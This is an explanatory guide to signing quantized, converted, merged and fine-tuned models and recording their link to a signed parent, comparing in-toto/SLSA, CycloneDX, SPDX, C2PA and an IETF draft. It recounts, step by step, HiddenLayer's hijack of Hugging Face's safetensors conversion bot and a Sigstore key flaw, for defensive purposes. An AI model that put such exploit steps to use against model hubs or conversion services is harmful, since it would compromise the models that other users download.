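# Signing quantized, converted, merged and fine-tuned models and linking them to a signed parent

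## What a model signature covers and why a derivative falls outside it

Signing a machine learning model means attaching a digital signature to its files, so that anyone who downloads them can check who published them and whether they have changed since. Software publishers have signed their programs for decades. Models need signatures at least as much, because people can learn almost nothing by reading a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Mihai Maruseac leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), he points out that a model's malicious behavior shows only when someone runs it. A model's name doesn't establish who published it either, since several accounts on the Hugging Face hub offer "Llama" models and only one of them belongs to Meta.

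A signature covers exact bytes. Many people who run an openly published model run a copy that somebody has converted to another file format, compressed, combined with a second model or trained further, so the developer's signature does not cover it. Below, the parent is the original model, the derivative is the new model, and the transformation is the step that produces it.

### Digests, signatures, certificates and logs

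A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length output called a digest. With SHA-256, a common choice, the digest is always 256 bits, whether the input is a one-line settings file or 20 gigabytes of weights. If one bit of the input changes, about half the bits of the digest change. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, so files with matching digests can be treated as identical. A mismatch shows that the files differ but not by how much. Two models whose weights differ only in the last decimal place have digests as different as those of two unrelated files.

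A digest also cannot show that the file was sound to begin with. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, writes that a software package's recorded hash shows that the bytes have not changed since someone recorded the hash, but not "whether they were ever the right bytes".

A digital signature links the bytes to a signer. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. A program computes the signature from the private key and the message, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. A certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority, which the verifier already trusts, that a given public key belongs to a given person, company or automated job.

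Traditional signing keys last for months or years, and a thief who copies one can sign in its owner's name until somebody notices. Sigstore, an open source signing project, avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account and expires after about ten minutes. The signer signs with the key and then discards it.

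That certificate has expired by the time anyone downloads the model, so the verifier needs evidence that the signing happened inside the ten minutes. This evidence usually comes from a transparency log, a public record to which entries can be added but from which none can be removed unnoticed. The log arranges the digests of its entries in a tree, hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on up to a single root digest, which the log's operator signs. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring digests on the path to the root, about thirty for a log of a billion entries. Altering an old entry changes the root, so anyone who kept an earlier root can detect the change.

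The log also protects signers. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who releases a model under the company's identity. Signing the model leaves a public entry in the log, which the company can find if it checks. Sigstore asks signers to monitor the log for their own names.

These mechanisms can themselves have flaws. *No, not RSA-2048*, published by the security firm Chainguard on December 3, 2026, describes how Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key under which one fixed 64-byte signature is valid for every message. Because of how Sigstore handled timestamps, an attacker who stole one login token could obtain one certificate for that key and keep signing new files with it indefinitely. Chainguard reported the flaw on November 22, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day, including one for Python. The model signing library described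 below is built on Sigstore's Python client, so anyone who verifies models with it should update that client.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

A published model is normally a folder containing several files of weights, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model processes. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) puts one signature over a list of all the files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if a publisher signed each file separately, somebody could mix validly signed files that were never meant to work together, such as the weights of one version and the tokenizer of another. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which works with any type of model file.

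1. The program computes a digest for every file in the folder. It can also cut very large files into pieces and hash the pieces in parallel. It skips Git's housekeeping files by default.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path next to its digest. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, adds in CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that the signer can also compute one root digest over the whole collection, so that other documents can refer to the model by a single value.
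3. It places the manifest in a statement that follows in-toto, a standard layout for signed claims about software. A type label marks the statement as a model signature.
4. It signs the statement and puts statement and signature together in one envelope.
5. It adds whatever a verifier will need, which may be a public key, a chain of certificates, or a Sigstore certificate with its log entry. It then saves everything as a separate file, by default model.sig, and leaves the model's own files as they were.

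To verify a model, the user supplies the signature file, the model folder and the identity of the expected signer. The identity is essential because a valid signature from an unknown party gives no reason to trust the model. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the program first checks the signature on the statement. It then hashes the files on disk, builds a second manifest and compares it with the signed one. Verification fails if the two differ.

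Successful verification shows that the files are the ones the named party signed. It does not show that the model is accurate, fair or free of backdoors, and it does not protect against tampering before signing. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible, ideally at the end of training, since an insider could otherwise alter the model between training and publication.

The library reached version 1.0 in April 2025, and the OMS specification followed in June so that programmers could implement the format in languages other than Python. The current release in July 2026 was 1.1.1, dated October 10, 2025, and Maruseac said then that 1.2 would come "soon". Older installations are worth checking because, according to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0.1 fixed a bug in the command-line scripts of 1.0. When verification failed, those scripts could also print that it had passed and return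 the success code. An automated pipeline that relied on that code would have let an altered model through.

### Who handles a model on its way to use

Google describes at least three stages in building an application on a large model. One team trains the model, another fine-tunes it for a task, and a third embeds the result in a product. The teams are often at different companies and pass models to each other through hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle.

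Four parties are involved. The model provider trains the parent and may sign it. NVIDIA, for example, has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. The quantizer or fine-tuner downloads the parent and publishes a derivative, and may be a company, a volunteer or the provider itself. The hosting hub stores and distributes the files. The deployer runs the model and must decide whether to accept it.

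One organisation can fill several of these roles. CoSAI notes that whoever creates a derivative consumes one model and produces another, and so takes on a producer's duties. A hub can be in the same position if it converts uploaded models to a new format. If it just signs what it receives, its signature shows only that a download matches the upload, as Nesbitt (2026) observes of software registries in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*. A release that an attacker pushed with a stolen password gets the same signature as a genuine one.

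### Four transformations

Format conversion rewrites a model for a different program. Providers commonly publish weights in the safetensors format, with the configuration and tokenizer in separate files. llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, reads GGUF, a format that packs all of this into a single file. A converter copies each tensor (a block of weights) under a new name, rearranges its rows for some architectures, and writes a new header with the settings and tokenizer. If the number format stays the same, every weight may keep its exact value, but the file differs from its first byte onwards, so its digest differs too.

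Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which shrinks the model and slightly changes the weights' values. One of the simplest 4-bit formats in llama.cpp takes 32 weights at a time, stores one shared 16-bit scale *d*, and replaces each weight *w* with a whole number *q* from −8 to 7, chosen so that *d* × *q* is close to *w*. The block shrinks from 64 bytes to 18, or 4.5 bits per weight. The rounding discards information, so nobody can recover the parent's exact weights from the derivative. More elaborate schemes choose their scales more carefully, and quantizers usually leave a few small tensors at higher precision, but every scheme replaces the bytes of nearly all the weights.

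Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually ones with the same architecture. In the simplest version, each new weight is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in the parents, *w* = *a* × *w*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *w*₂, where *a* is the first parent's share. This changes the bytes of every weight on which the parents differ. Merging can also mean folding an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one base model, into a model. This alters only the tensors the adapter was trained for, but any weight file that contains an altered tensor has a new digest.

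Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data. Full fine-tuning adjusts nearly all the weights, and the developer may also add words to the tokenizer or edit the template that arranges a conversation into text. Fine-tuning with an adapter leaves the parent's files unchanged and writes the new weights to a separate file. The parent's signature still verifies on the parent's folder, but it doesn't cover the adapter, which may change the model's behaviour a great deal.

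### A signed 16-bit model becomes a 4-bit GGUF file

IBM signs models in its Granite family. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check them, but still calls the feature experimental. The user first makes sure that the large weight files have downloaded, since Git can leave small placeholders instead, and that nobody has added, removed or modified a file. The user then runs the verification command, specifying IBM's login service and the expected signer, which for Granite is an IBM account.

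Suppose a volunteer does all this with a 16-bit Granite model and the check succeeds. The volunteer then converts the model to GGUF, quantizes it to 4 bits and uploads the result. This reduces its size from 2 gigabytes per billion weights to a little under 0.6. IBM's manifest lists the configuration, the tokenizer files and the 16-bit weight files, each with its digest. It has no entry for the GGUF file, and none of its digests matches that file.

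If a deployer checks the new file against IBM's signature anyway, the result depends on what is in the folder. Suppose it contains only the GGUF file and a copy of IBM's model.sig. The signature on the manifest is still valid because IBM signed that list of files, but comparing the list with the folder fails because every listed file is missing and an unlisted one is present. When Red Hat deleted only the configuration file from a signed Granite model, the program stopped with the error "Signature mismatch". The deployer should expect the same error, although nobody has tampered with anything.

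If the GGUF file sits in the same folder as the complete set of originals, the check also fails, because an extra file counts as a mismatch. Version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore files the manifest doesn't list. With that option on, the check succeeds, but the program has verified the 16-bit files and skipped the GGUF file. It would print the same success message if an attacker had replaced the GGUF file.

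Neither the error in the first folder nor the success in the second is evidence for or against the new derivative file, because IBM's signature covers other files.

A deployer who wants to rely on the GGUF file still has two questions. The first is who vouches for the new bytes. OMS accepts files of any format, so the volunteer, or someone else willing to answer for the file, can sign it with existing tools, just as IBM signed the original. CoSAI holds that a producer must sign every derivative, including quantized and fine-tuned models.

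The volunteer's signature does not prove that the quantized file came from the signed parent, because the volunteer could have quantized some other model and given the file Granite's name. Linking the two requires a lineage statement, a signed record that a derivative with one digest came from a parent with another digest by a named process. At present, an OMS signature file can hold only one kind of claim. Maruseac says that version 2 should hold several, such as a claim that one model is a quantization of another. Even then, the deployer must trust the signer's claim unless someone else can repeat the quantization and get the same file.

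## Deciding who signs the derivative

Anyone who holds a derivative can sign it. The party that ran the transformation should usually do so, because only that party knows first-hand which parent and settings it used. That party may be the original provider, an independent quantizer or fine-tuner, or a conversion service. A deploying organisation can also sign a file that somebody else made to mark it as accepted for its own use, but the signature file will look the same as one from the party that made the derivative.

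| Signer | What the signature asserts | What the user must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Original provider | We released this version of our model | The provider's conversion process as well as its training |
| Independent quantizer or fine-tuner | I released this file | That party's honesty, skill and account security |
| Hub or conversion service | Somebody uploaded this file to us, or our converter produced it | The service's security and, for uploads, the uploader |
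| Deploying organisation | We have accepted this file for use here | The organisation's own checks |

### Origin and faithfulness

A valid signature on a derivative proves its origin. Most deployers also want to know whether the derivative is faithful, meaning that it is the stated parent with only the stated transformation applied. The signature is no evidence of that, because the signing program reads only the derivative's files. If a quantizer trains a backdoor into Granite, quantizes the result and signs it as a 4-bit Granite, the signature verifies. It also verifies if an honest quantizer started from a tampered download.

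A signed statement that names the parent lets the deployer hold the signer to that claim, but the claim can be false. CoSAI relies on reputation to deal with this. Consumers decide whether they trust the signer's identity, check the signature, and then believe the claim. If it turns out to be false, they trust that signer less. This works only if somebody discovers the false claim, which is unlikely to happen by accident with quantized models, because even a model quantized from the stated parent behaves slightly differently from it.

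A derivative can be made faithfully from its parent and still perform poorly. In *antares-1b-GGUF*, the volunteer mattjoyce tested nine GGUF versions of Antares-1B, a model that Cisco fine-tuned from a small Granite model to find vulnerable code. On a benchmark of 499 tasks, where a perfect score is 1, the 16-bit file scored 0.174, a 5-bit file scored 0.172, and a 3-bit file scored 0.040. The 2-bit file scored zero because it could not produce any valid commands for the tools it was supposed to use. All nine files came from the same parent through the same program, and an honest quantizer could have signed all of them.

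Some quantizers also make deliberate changes beyond quantization. Unsloth, for example, advertises fixes to the chat template in its *granite-4.1-30b-GGUF*. The fixes may well be improvements, but they make the file more than a quantization of IBM's model, and a deployer learns this only if the signer mentions it.

### The provider signs its own derivatives

When the provider makes the derivative, a deployer who already trusts the provider to train the model doesn't have to trust anyone else. The provider also knows which version of the weights it meant to release, which outsiders sometimes can't determine. For example, mattjoyce ran the 16-bit Antares model seven times and measured an average score of 0.1735, while Cisco's model card reports 0.209. Running the model with different software made almost no difference. Cisco may have tested the model differently or scored a different version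 from the one it published, but outsiders can't tell which from the published files.

NVIDIA uses this arrangement in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows how to verify a pruned ONNX version of DashCamNet, a vision model for vehicle cameras. Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least, and ONNX is an exchange format that many programs can read, so the signed files are a derivative. NVIDIA signs after training, optimization and packaging, just before publication, so the signature covers the exact bytes that users run. The example verifies those bytes without reference to the unpruned model.

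The example also downloads NVIDIA's certificate from the same service as the model. Someone who took control of that service could replace both. A careful user keeps an earlier copy of the certificate or gets it through another channel.

IBM signs its original Granite weights. Its *granite-4.1-8b* repository contains an 11-kilobyte model.sig and four safetensors files. IBM also makes GGUF versions itself, using an automated GitHub pipeline described in IBM's *gguf*. The pipeline downloads an official Granite model, converts it with a fixed release of llama.cpp, quantizes it, tests the results and uploads them to a separate repository. It produces language models in up to 15 formats. In one documented test, the pipeline prompts the model to explain why the sky is blue and searches the answer for "Rayleigh", "scatter" or "atmosphere". This kind of test catches a broken file but would probably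 miss a subtly altered one.

Nothing in IBM's documentation suggests that it signs these GGUF files. The pipeline description includes no signing step, and the model card for *granite-4.0-h-tiny-GGUF* names the base model but doesn't explain how to verify a signature. An IBM GGUF repository for Granite 3.2, from early 2025, holds 15 model files and no signature. That repository is older than version 1.0 of the signing library, so it is weak evidence about newer repositories, and a deployer should check for a signature file in the specific repository they use.

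The upload messages for Granite 3.2 name the pipeline run that produced the files. This helps someone trace a file, but the message is ordinary text that anyone with IBM's upload token could write.

IBM could have the pipeline sign its own output. Sigstore recommends that every machine learning pipeline sign its models, and the certificate can name the automated job instead of a person. The deployer would then have to expect the GGUF pipeline's identity, which would differ from the e-mail address IBM uses to sign the original weights.

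Provider signing fails if someone compromises the provider's own systems. Google (2025) says that signing lets users trust a model if they assume nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. For a derivative, users also have to assume nobody has compromised the conversion infrastructure.

Providers also don't make every version that people want. IBM converts only selected models, mainly those that its partners' software supports or that its public demonstrations use. Its list of formats includes none of the "IQ" types, which offer better quality for their size at low bit counts. Users who want those must get them from somebody else or quantize the model themselves.

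### An independent quantizer or fine-tuner signs

bartowski, in *granite-4.2-8b-GGUF*, offers 24 versions of one Granite model, from 3.5 to 17.6 gigabytes, several of them in IQ formats. The model card links to IBM's original and gives the llama.cpp release. The repository also includes the importance matrix, which tells the quantizer which weights matter most, and the sample text behind it. This is a good deal more than many quantizers disclose. However, the card mentions no signature and lists no digests.

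Without a signature, the main evidence that bartowski made a file is the account name on Hugging Face, which is lost when somebody copies the file elsewhere. The 4-bit file that bartowski recommends is called granite-4.2-8b-Q4_K_M.gguf. IBM names its own GGUF files in the same pattern, so a copy on a company server could have come from either. IBM asks anyone who releases a derivative to put their own name first, as in "acme-Granite-reasoning", and not to imply that IBM made or endorsed it. Signing under the quantizer's own identity also distinguishes the derivative from IBM's releases, and a program can check the signature.

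Publishing digests is a partial substitute for signing. mattjoyce lists the SHA-256 digest of every Antares file, along with the exact revision of Cisco's model. mattjoyce also surveyed a dozen or more other community GGUF repositories of that model, and none published digests as of August 2, 2026. But mattjoyce's digests are on the same page as the files, so anyone who took over the account could replace both. If mattjoyce signed through Sigstore with a separate login, an attacker would also have to take over that login, and the false signature would leave an entry in the transparency log.

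Deployers have to trust the quantizer's honesty and competence, and often know the quantizer only by a pseudonym. They can still build up experience with a pseudonymous quantizer if the certificate always names the same account. They need to learn the right account from a reliable source, because the repository's name may not reveal it. For example, the files in LM Studio Community's *granite-3.1-8b-instruct-GGUF* come from bartowski's account, although the repository belongs to an organisation. A deployer cannot guess which of the two should appear on a signature, so the publisher has to state it.

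This arrangement fails if the quantizer lies, picks the wrong parent or loses control of a computer. In the last case, an attacker may be able to alter a file before the quantizer signs it in good faith.

The fine-tuner often has to be the one who signs a fine-tuned model, because they chose the training data and produced any new behaviour. Cisco built Antares from IBM's Granite, so Cisco, not IBM, can vouch for Antares. A volunteer who quantizes Antares can vouch only for the quantization.

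### A hub or conversion service signs

Hubs could sign far more models than individual publishers are likely to. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's model hub, in which authors upload models as usual and the hub automatically signs them through Sigstore in the uploader's name. The hub stores the signature beside the model, and users see a "signed" status and can verify the signature themselves. They can also see which account uploaded the file, which a signature in the hub's own name would not show.

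The hub controls both the logins and the signing, so an attacker who controls the hub can sign as any of its users. An attacker who steals a user's password can sign as that user. Both attacks leave entries in the log, but these help only if the user monitors the log.

NVIDIA acts as a hub for some models. Its announcement shows a "Signed" badge on Meta's Llama 3.1. Users verify the signature against NVIDIA's certificate, which shows that NVIDIA published the files. They still have to trust that NVIDIA obtained the right files from Meta.

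A conversion service can attest to the conversion as well as the upload, because it performs the conversion itself. One such service is *gguf-my-repo*, from ggml-org, the organisation behind llama.cpp. The user logs in with a Hugging Face account and chooses a model, and the service converts it and puts the result in the user's own account. The service asks for permission to read, write and manage the user's repositories, according to Free2AI's *GGUF My Repo*, which reproduces the service's settings. MLX Community's *MLX-my-repo* does the same for MLX, another model format.

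The output currently gives users little evidence of its origin. Triangle104's repository *granite-3.2-8b-instruct-Q8_0-GGUF*, set up with this service, holds a model card, a Git settings file and an 8.7-gigabyte model, but no signature. The card in sizzlebop's *granite-4.0-h-tiny-IQ4_NL-GGUF* includes a statement that gguf-my-repo converted the model from IBM's original. The statement is probably true, but anyone can paste it into a card.

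A conversion service is the natural signer for the files it produces. It could record the digests of its input and output and sign both, giving users a statement from a party that ran the conversion and had no stake in the particular model. If the account holder signs instead, they vouch for a process that ran on someone else's computer. They might not even notice, because the service uploads with their permission and the upload could be signed automatically.

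A conversion service also lets strangers choose its input, a weakness that most other signers can avoid. This made Hugging Face's safetensors conversion service a point of attack. Many publishers used to store models in pickle, a format that can run a program when someone opens the file. To remove that danger, Hugging Face developed safetensors, which holds only weights, and set up a service to convert older models. Anyone could submit any public repository, and a bot named SFconvertbot then offered the converted file to the repository's owner.

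To convert a pickle file, the service had to open it. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) had already listed the conversion program as vulnerable to this kind of attack. In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* demonstrated it:

1. HiddenLayer, a security company, hid a small program in a model file and submitted the file to the service. The program ran as soon as the converter opened the file.
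2. The converter rejected any result whose size differed from the original by more than 1%. The hidden program replaced that check with a harmless function, and the conversion went through.
3. The program contacted an outside server, which showed that it could have sent out the bot's access token. With the token, an attacker could have proposed changes to any repository on the site in the bot's name.
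4. In a replica of the service, HiddenLayer replaced part of the running code, and the change was still there after a refresh. An attacker could therefore have altered the models that other people converted later.

HiddenLayer did not take the token, and it found no sign of compromise in a widely used Google model that had accepted the bot's file. But the bot had made 42,657 contributions by then. Repository owners tended to accept them without question, even though they could not have spotted a substitution by looking at the file.

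HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the weakness before publishing, so that Hugging Face could close the service or add safeguards. HiddenLayer's account does not describe any changes Hugging Face then made, so we can learn more from the episode about the weakness than about how to fix it. HiddenLayer advised keeping untrusted code out of any application that performs an important community service.

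Signing would not have helped if the service had kept its signing credentials in the same place as the bot's token, because the attacker could have used them to give hijacked models valid signatures. A service that signs models should convert each one in a fresh, isolated environment and keep its upload token and signing credentials outside that environment.

### The deploying organisation signs for internal use

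A company that runs derivatives from several sources can check each one when it arrives and sign those it accepts. Its production machines then need to recognise only one signer. This approach also works for derivatives that arrive unsigned. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes tools for it. The company signs the model by hand or in its build pipeline, and an add-on validates the signature in Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines.

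The organisation can go further and make the derivative itself. It downloads IBM's signed weights, verifies them, quantizes them on its own machines and signs the result. No outside quantizer is involved, and the organisation has seen both the parent and the derivative. This takes modest computing power for a plain quantization and is preferable when a mistake would be serious. It is less practical for a fine-tune, because the organisation would need the training data and enough computing power to train the model.

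An internal signature is only as reliable as the checks made before signing. If staff sign whatever a team asks for, a tampered file gets the same signature as a sound one, and production machines cannot distinguish the two. The company should therefore keep any original signature and a record of what it checked. The internal signature is of little use to outsiders, who cannot judge those checks. Signing through Sigstore's public log discloses that the company signed something. A company that wants to avoid this can use its own certificates instead.

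A vendor can also check and sign models for its customers. An entry in Red Hat's issue tracker proposes that the company sign the validated models it distributes, so that customers can rely on its checks instead of doing their own. The signature would mean that Red Hat had accepted the model, regardless of who quantized it.

### Keeping the child's signature separate from the parent's

Issue 588 in Sigstore's model-transparency project, which develops the signing library, proposes that a child's signature be completely independent of its parent's, so none of these signers would build the parent's signature into the new one. A careful quantizer still verifies the parent before starting. But the new signature only has to show whether anyone has altered the new files since they were signed, and the parent's name belongs in a separate record.

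*OMS model signature and other attestations*, a companion proposal by ralphbean, gives a practical reason for keeping such records out of the signature. People add statements about a model throughout its life, such as security scans and audits. If the signature covered the file that collects these statements, every addition would invalidate the signature.

IBM's repository shows a similar problem with the parent's signature. IBM last updated model.sig about a month after it uploaded the Granite 4.1 weights, around the same time as it updated the README, which the signature also covers. A quantized model that included an earlier signature would now be linked to an outdated one, even though the parent's weights had not changed.

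Including the parent's signature with the derivative would not prove that the derivative came from that parent. IBM's signature file is public, so anyone can copy it into an unrelated model's folder and sign the whole folder.

Keeping the records separate has a drawback, which ralphbean acknowledges. An intermediary can delete the record that names the parent after the publisher has signed, and the derivative will still verify, though a consumer may want to know about the deletion. ralphbean proposes that consumers set a policy requiring certain statements from certain signers. That is a sound approach for a company with a security team, but a hobbyist who runs only the verification command will see it succeed and may never learn that a record is missing.

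Independence also means that withdrawing a parent model does not invalidate the signatures on its derivatives. If IBM withdrew a Granite release after finding that someone had tampered with it, every signature on a quantized copy would still verify. A deployer could identify the affected copies only from records that include the parent's digest.

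## Writing a signed statement that names the parent

A lineage statement needs the digests of the derivative and each parent, the process and settings used to produce the derivative, and a signer. A name such as "Granite 8B" cannot replace the parent's digest, because it could refer to any of several releases. A deployer can use the process and settings to work out what differences to expect between parent and derivative. The signer is responsible if any of the statement is untrue.

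CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim about a model:

- An integrity claim ties a model to a digest. An ordinary model signature is an integrity claim.
- A provenance claim is that a model "has been generated by following process P with inputs I". A lineage statement is a provenance claim.
- A property claim covers anything else about the model, such as its score on a benchmark.

CoSAI ends its integrity, property and provenance claims with the words "as attested by identity A", so they all depend on trust in the signer. Anyone can still check an integrity claim by hashing the files, and a property claim by running the benchmark again. A provenance claim is harder to check because it describes something that happened once on somebody else's computer, and hashing the finished file cannot confirm it.

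### An example for a 4-bit file

in-toto, the layout that OMS uses for model signatures, also works for lineage. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject, which identifies one or more files, and a predicate, which contains the claim about them. The most suitable predicate for a quantized model comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for recording how people build software. SLSA wrote its provenance format for programs, but quantization is also a build, in which a known tool turns recorded inputs into an output file.

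For the 4-bit GGUF file that the volunteer made from IBM's signed 16-bit Granite model, the lineage statement could look like this:

```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "volunteer-granite-8b-Q4_0.gguf",
      "digest": { "sha256": "7c1e..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "convert-and-quantize-gguf v1",
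      "externalParameters": {
        "parent": "ibm-granite/granite-8b",
        "format": "Q4_0"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "parent model",
          "digest": { "sha256": "a94b..." } },
        { "name": "parent model.sig",
          "digest": { "sha256": "03df..." } },
        { "name": "llama.cpp",
          "digest": { "gitCommit": "5e8a..." } }
      ]
    },
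    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "volunteer's workstation" }
    }
  }
}
```

The digests in this example are invented and shortened. The example also uses plain names for the types and the builder, where a real statement uses full URLs.

**`_type` and `predicateType`** tell a program which rules to use when it reads the statement and the claim inside it.

**`subject`** identifies the derivative. The name is optional, and in-toto matches files purely by digest, so the statement still applies after somebody renames or copies the file. The entry can hold digests from several hash functions, and in-toto treats two entries as matching if any one digest agrees. A deployer should therefore decide in advance which functions to accept. Otherwise, if the entry includes a digest from a broken function such as SHA-1, an attacker might need to match only that one.

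**`buildType`** identifies the process. SLSA recommends that its address lead to a readable description with unambiguous instructions and a complete example. The example in this section treats conversion to GGUF and quantization as one process. The volunteer could also write two statements, one for a 16-bit GGUF file and one for the 4-bit file. The digest of the 16-bit file would then appear as the subject of the first statement and as a dependency in the second, which is how statements form a signature chain.

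**`externalParameters`** holds the volunteer's choices. SLSA treats these as untrusted, requires deployers to check them, and advises rejecting any they don't recognise. If the volunteer had used an option to replace some of the tensors, that option would belong here, and a deployer expecting a plain quantization should refuse the file.

**`resolvedDependencies`** lists the inputs with their digests. In the example, these are the parent, the parent's signature file and the exact version of llama.cpp. A rebuild usually needs more, such as details of the build environment.

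The parent is a folder, so it has no single file digest. ralphbean, in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, uses the root digest that the OMS tools compute over all of a model's files. IBM's signature contains the same digest, so a deployer can compare it directly with the one in the lineage statement. But correcting the README also changes the root digest, so an older statement no longer matches once the publisher signs the folder again. A quantizer can also list the digests of the parent's weight files, which will be unchanged in the new signature.

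**`builder.id`** identifies whoever ran the process. Under SLSA, this includes the hardware and people as well as the software. When a volunteer runs the process on a home computer, the builder is just the volunteer. With a conversion service, the builder and the signer can be different parties, and SLSA requires deployers to accept only specific pairs of signer and builder. For example, GitHub may sign for builds that ran on GitHub's build service, but not for builds that ran on Google's.

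The deployer learns who signed the statement from the certificate that comes with it, as with a model signature. The statement itself does not name the signer.

### How the other formats compare

The most common record of a model's parent is the `base_model` line that a publisher can add to the header of a Hugging Face model card. It gives the name of the parent's repository, and a further line can mark the derivative as quantized, fine-tuned, merged or an adapter. The site uses these lines to link parents and derivatives, which makes them useful for searching. But a repository's contents can change while its name stays the same, and anyone can enter any name. If the quantizer signs the whole folder, the model signature also covers the model card, so the deployer knows who named the parent but still has no digest for it.

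CycloneDX and SPDX are standards for bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of what a product contains. In 2019, CycloneDX introduced full support for pedigrees, which list a component's ancestors and descendants and the changes between them. The ancestor in the official CycloneDX example has a group, a name and a version but no hash, so someone who copies the example will leave the hash out. The author can add one, because an ancestor entry has the same structure as any other component entry. A newer part of the standard, formulation, describes how a component was made.

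A pedigree can also list variants. MetaCPAN, a site for Perl software, documents these as components whose relationship is unknown. One may derive from the other, or both may share an ancestor. A model that looks like a copy of another can honestly be recorded as a variant when nobody has established which came first.

Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* makes the signature optional. Some details may change in version 2.0, which CycloneDX scheduled for autumn 2026 and expected Ecma to approve in December.

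An SPDX 3 file can record that one item descends from another, hashes of both, and the build that connects them, but the format has no signature of its own. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), warns that an attacker can edit an unsigned file in the older SPDX 2.3 format, including its checksums. Putting the file inside a signed envelope, such as an in-toto statement, fixes this for either version.

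C2PA developed the Content Credentials format to show where images and videos came from and whether anyone has altered them. A credential is a signed record that can list the materials used to make a file, called ingredients, each with an address and a hash. For a fine-tuned model, the ingredients are the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, and C2PA recommends the same for adapters. Model files can't contain a credential as image files can, so the credential goes in a separate file.

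C2PA also suggests giving each intermediate checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) a credential that lists the previous checkpoint as an ingredient. A deployer could then trace two later releases to the checkpoint they both branched from. An ingredient can have its own credential, so a deployer can also check the parent's signature. The guidance covers fine-tuning but not quantization, and has no fields for a number format or quantization tool.

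Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a record specifically for quantized models. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it lapses after six months unless somebody renews or replaces it. Version 00, from March 2026, defines a chain of signed records from the training data to each output of a running model. Its quantization record contains:

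- the parent's name, the hash of its weights, its signature, and a hash of the signed record about it;
- the quantization method and the hash of the quantized file;
- the name of the quantization program and the hash of its binary;
- for each layer, a hash before and after quantization and two measures of the rounding error, which are meant to expose tampering;
- a time, an issuer and a signature.

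This is more than any of the other formats requires, and the hash of the program's binary is especially useful because the same source code can compile into different binaries. But the draft has gaps. It computes the parent's hash from the weight tensors joined in "canonical order", but does not define that order. OMS hashes files instead, so a deployer couldn't find the draft's parent hash in IBM's signature. The draft's hash also leaves out the tokenizer and configuration. The draft has no field for an importance matrix, although many quantizers use one. Its instructions for checking a full chain go from the deployed model to the original weights and then to the training data, without checking the quantization record.

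| Format | Identifies the parent by digest | Signed | Describes the transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| in-toto with SLSA provenance | Yes, if the author lists the parent as a dependency | Yes, in an envelope | Yes, with a build type and parameters |
| CycloneDX pedigree | Optional | Optional | Partly, and more fully with formulation |
| SPDX 3 | Optional | Only in an outer envelope | Yes, if the author includes the build |
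| C2PA ingredients | Yes | Yes | Inputs only, with no quantization settings |
| Hugging Face `base_model` | No, by repository name | Only if a model signature covers the card | One word, such as "quantized" |
| Sharif's draft, version 00 | Yes, but by weights and not by files | Yes | Yes, for quantization |

CycloneDX has a place for a signature, and both CycloneDX and SPDX files can go into a signed envelope. Sharif's argument that the two formats provide no cryptographic verification is therefore too strong, but it is fair for files whose authors take no extra steps.

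For a quantized model, in-toto with SLSA provenance is currently the best choice. It has fields for everything the statement needs, and existing signing tools support it. The quantizer should also fill in `base_model`, because people look there first.

Developers disagree on whether the parent belongs in the provenance. In *Relationship between resolvedDependencies and an SBOM?*, ralphbean asks the SLSA project how its list of dependencies relates to a bill of materials (SBOM), since both can contain the same items. One position in the model signing project is that the SBOM should list the parent and the datasets, and the provenance should describe only the build. This argument is stronger for a fine-tuned model, which may have dozens of inputs, than for a quantized model, which has one important input. A deployer who wants to repeat the quantization needs that input's digest next to the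 tool and settings. Recording the parent in both places does no harm as long as the digests match.

### Keeping the statement outside the model signature

The volunteer now has a model signature and a lineage statement for the same file. Putting the lineage statement in the model's folder and signing the whole folder would keep anyone from removing or replacing the statement unnoticed. In issue 586 of the model-transparency project, ralphbean argues against this because later additions to the signed records would invalidate the model signature.

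ralphbean shows how such records accumulate by following a model from its producer to a company that uses it. The producer adds a signature, a provenance record and a bill of materials. The hub may add its own signature. The company's security team adds another signature with a summary of what it verified, and a quality team later adds test results. ralphbean would like to collect all of these in a single file with one record per line.

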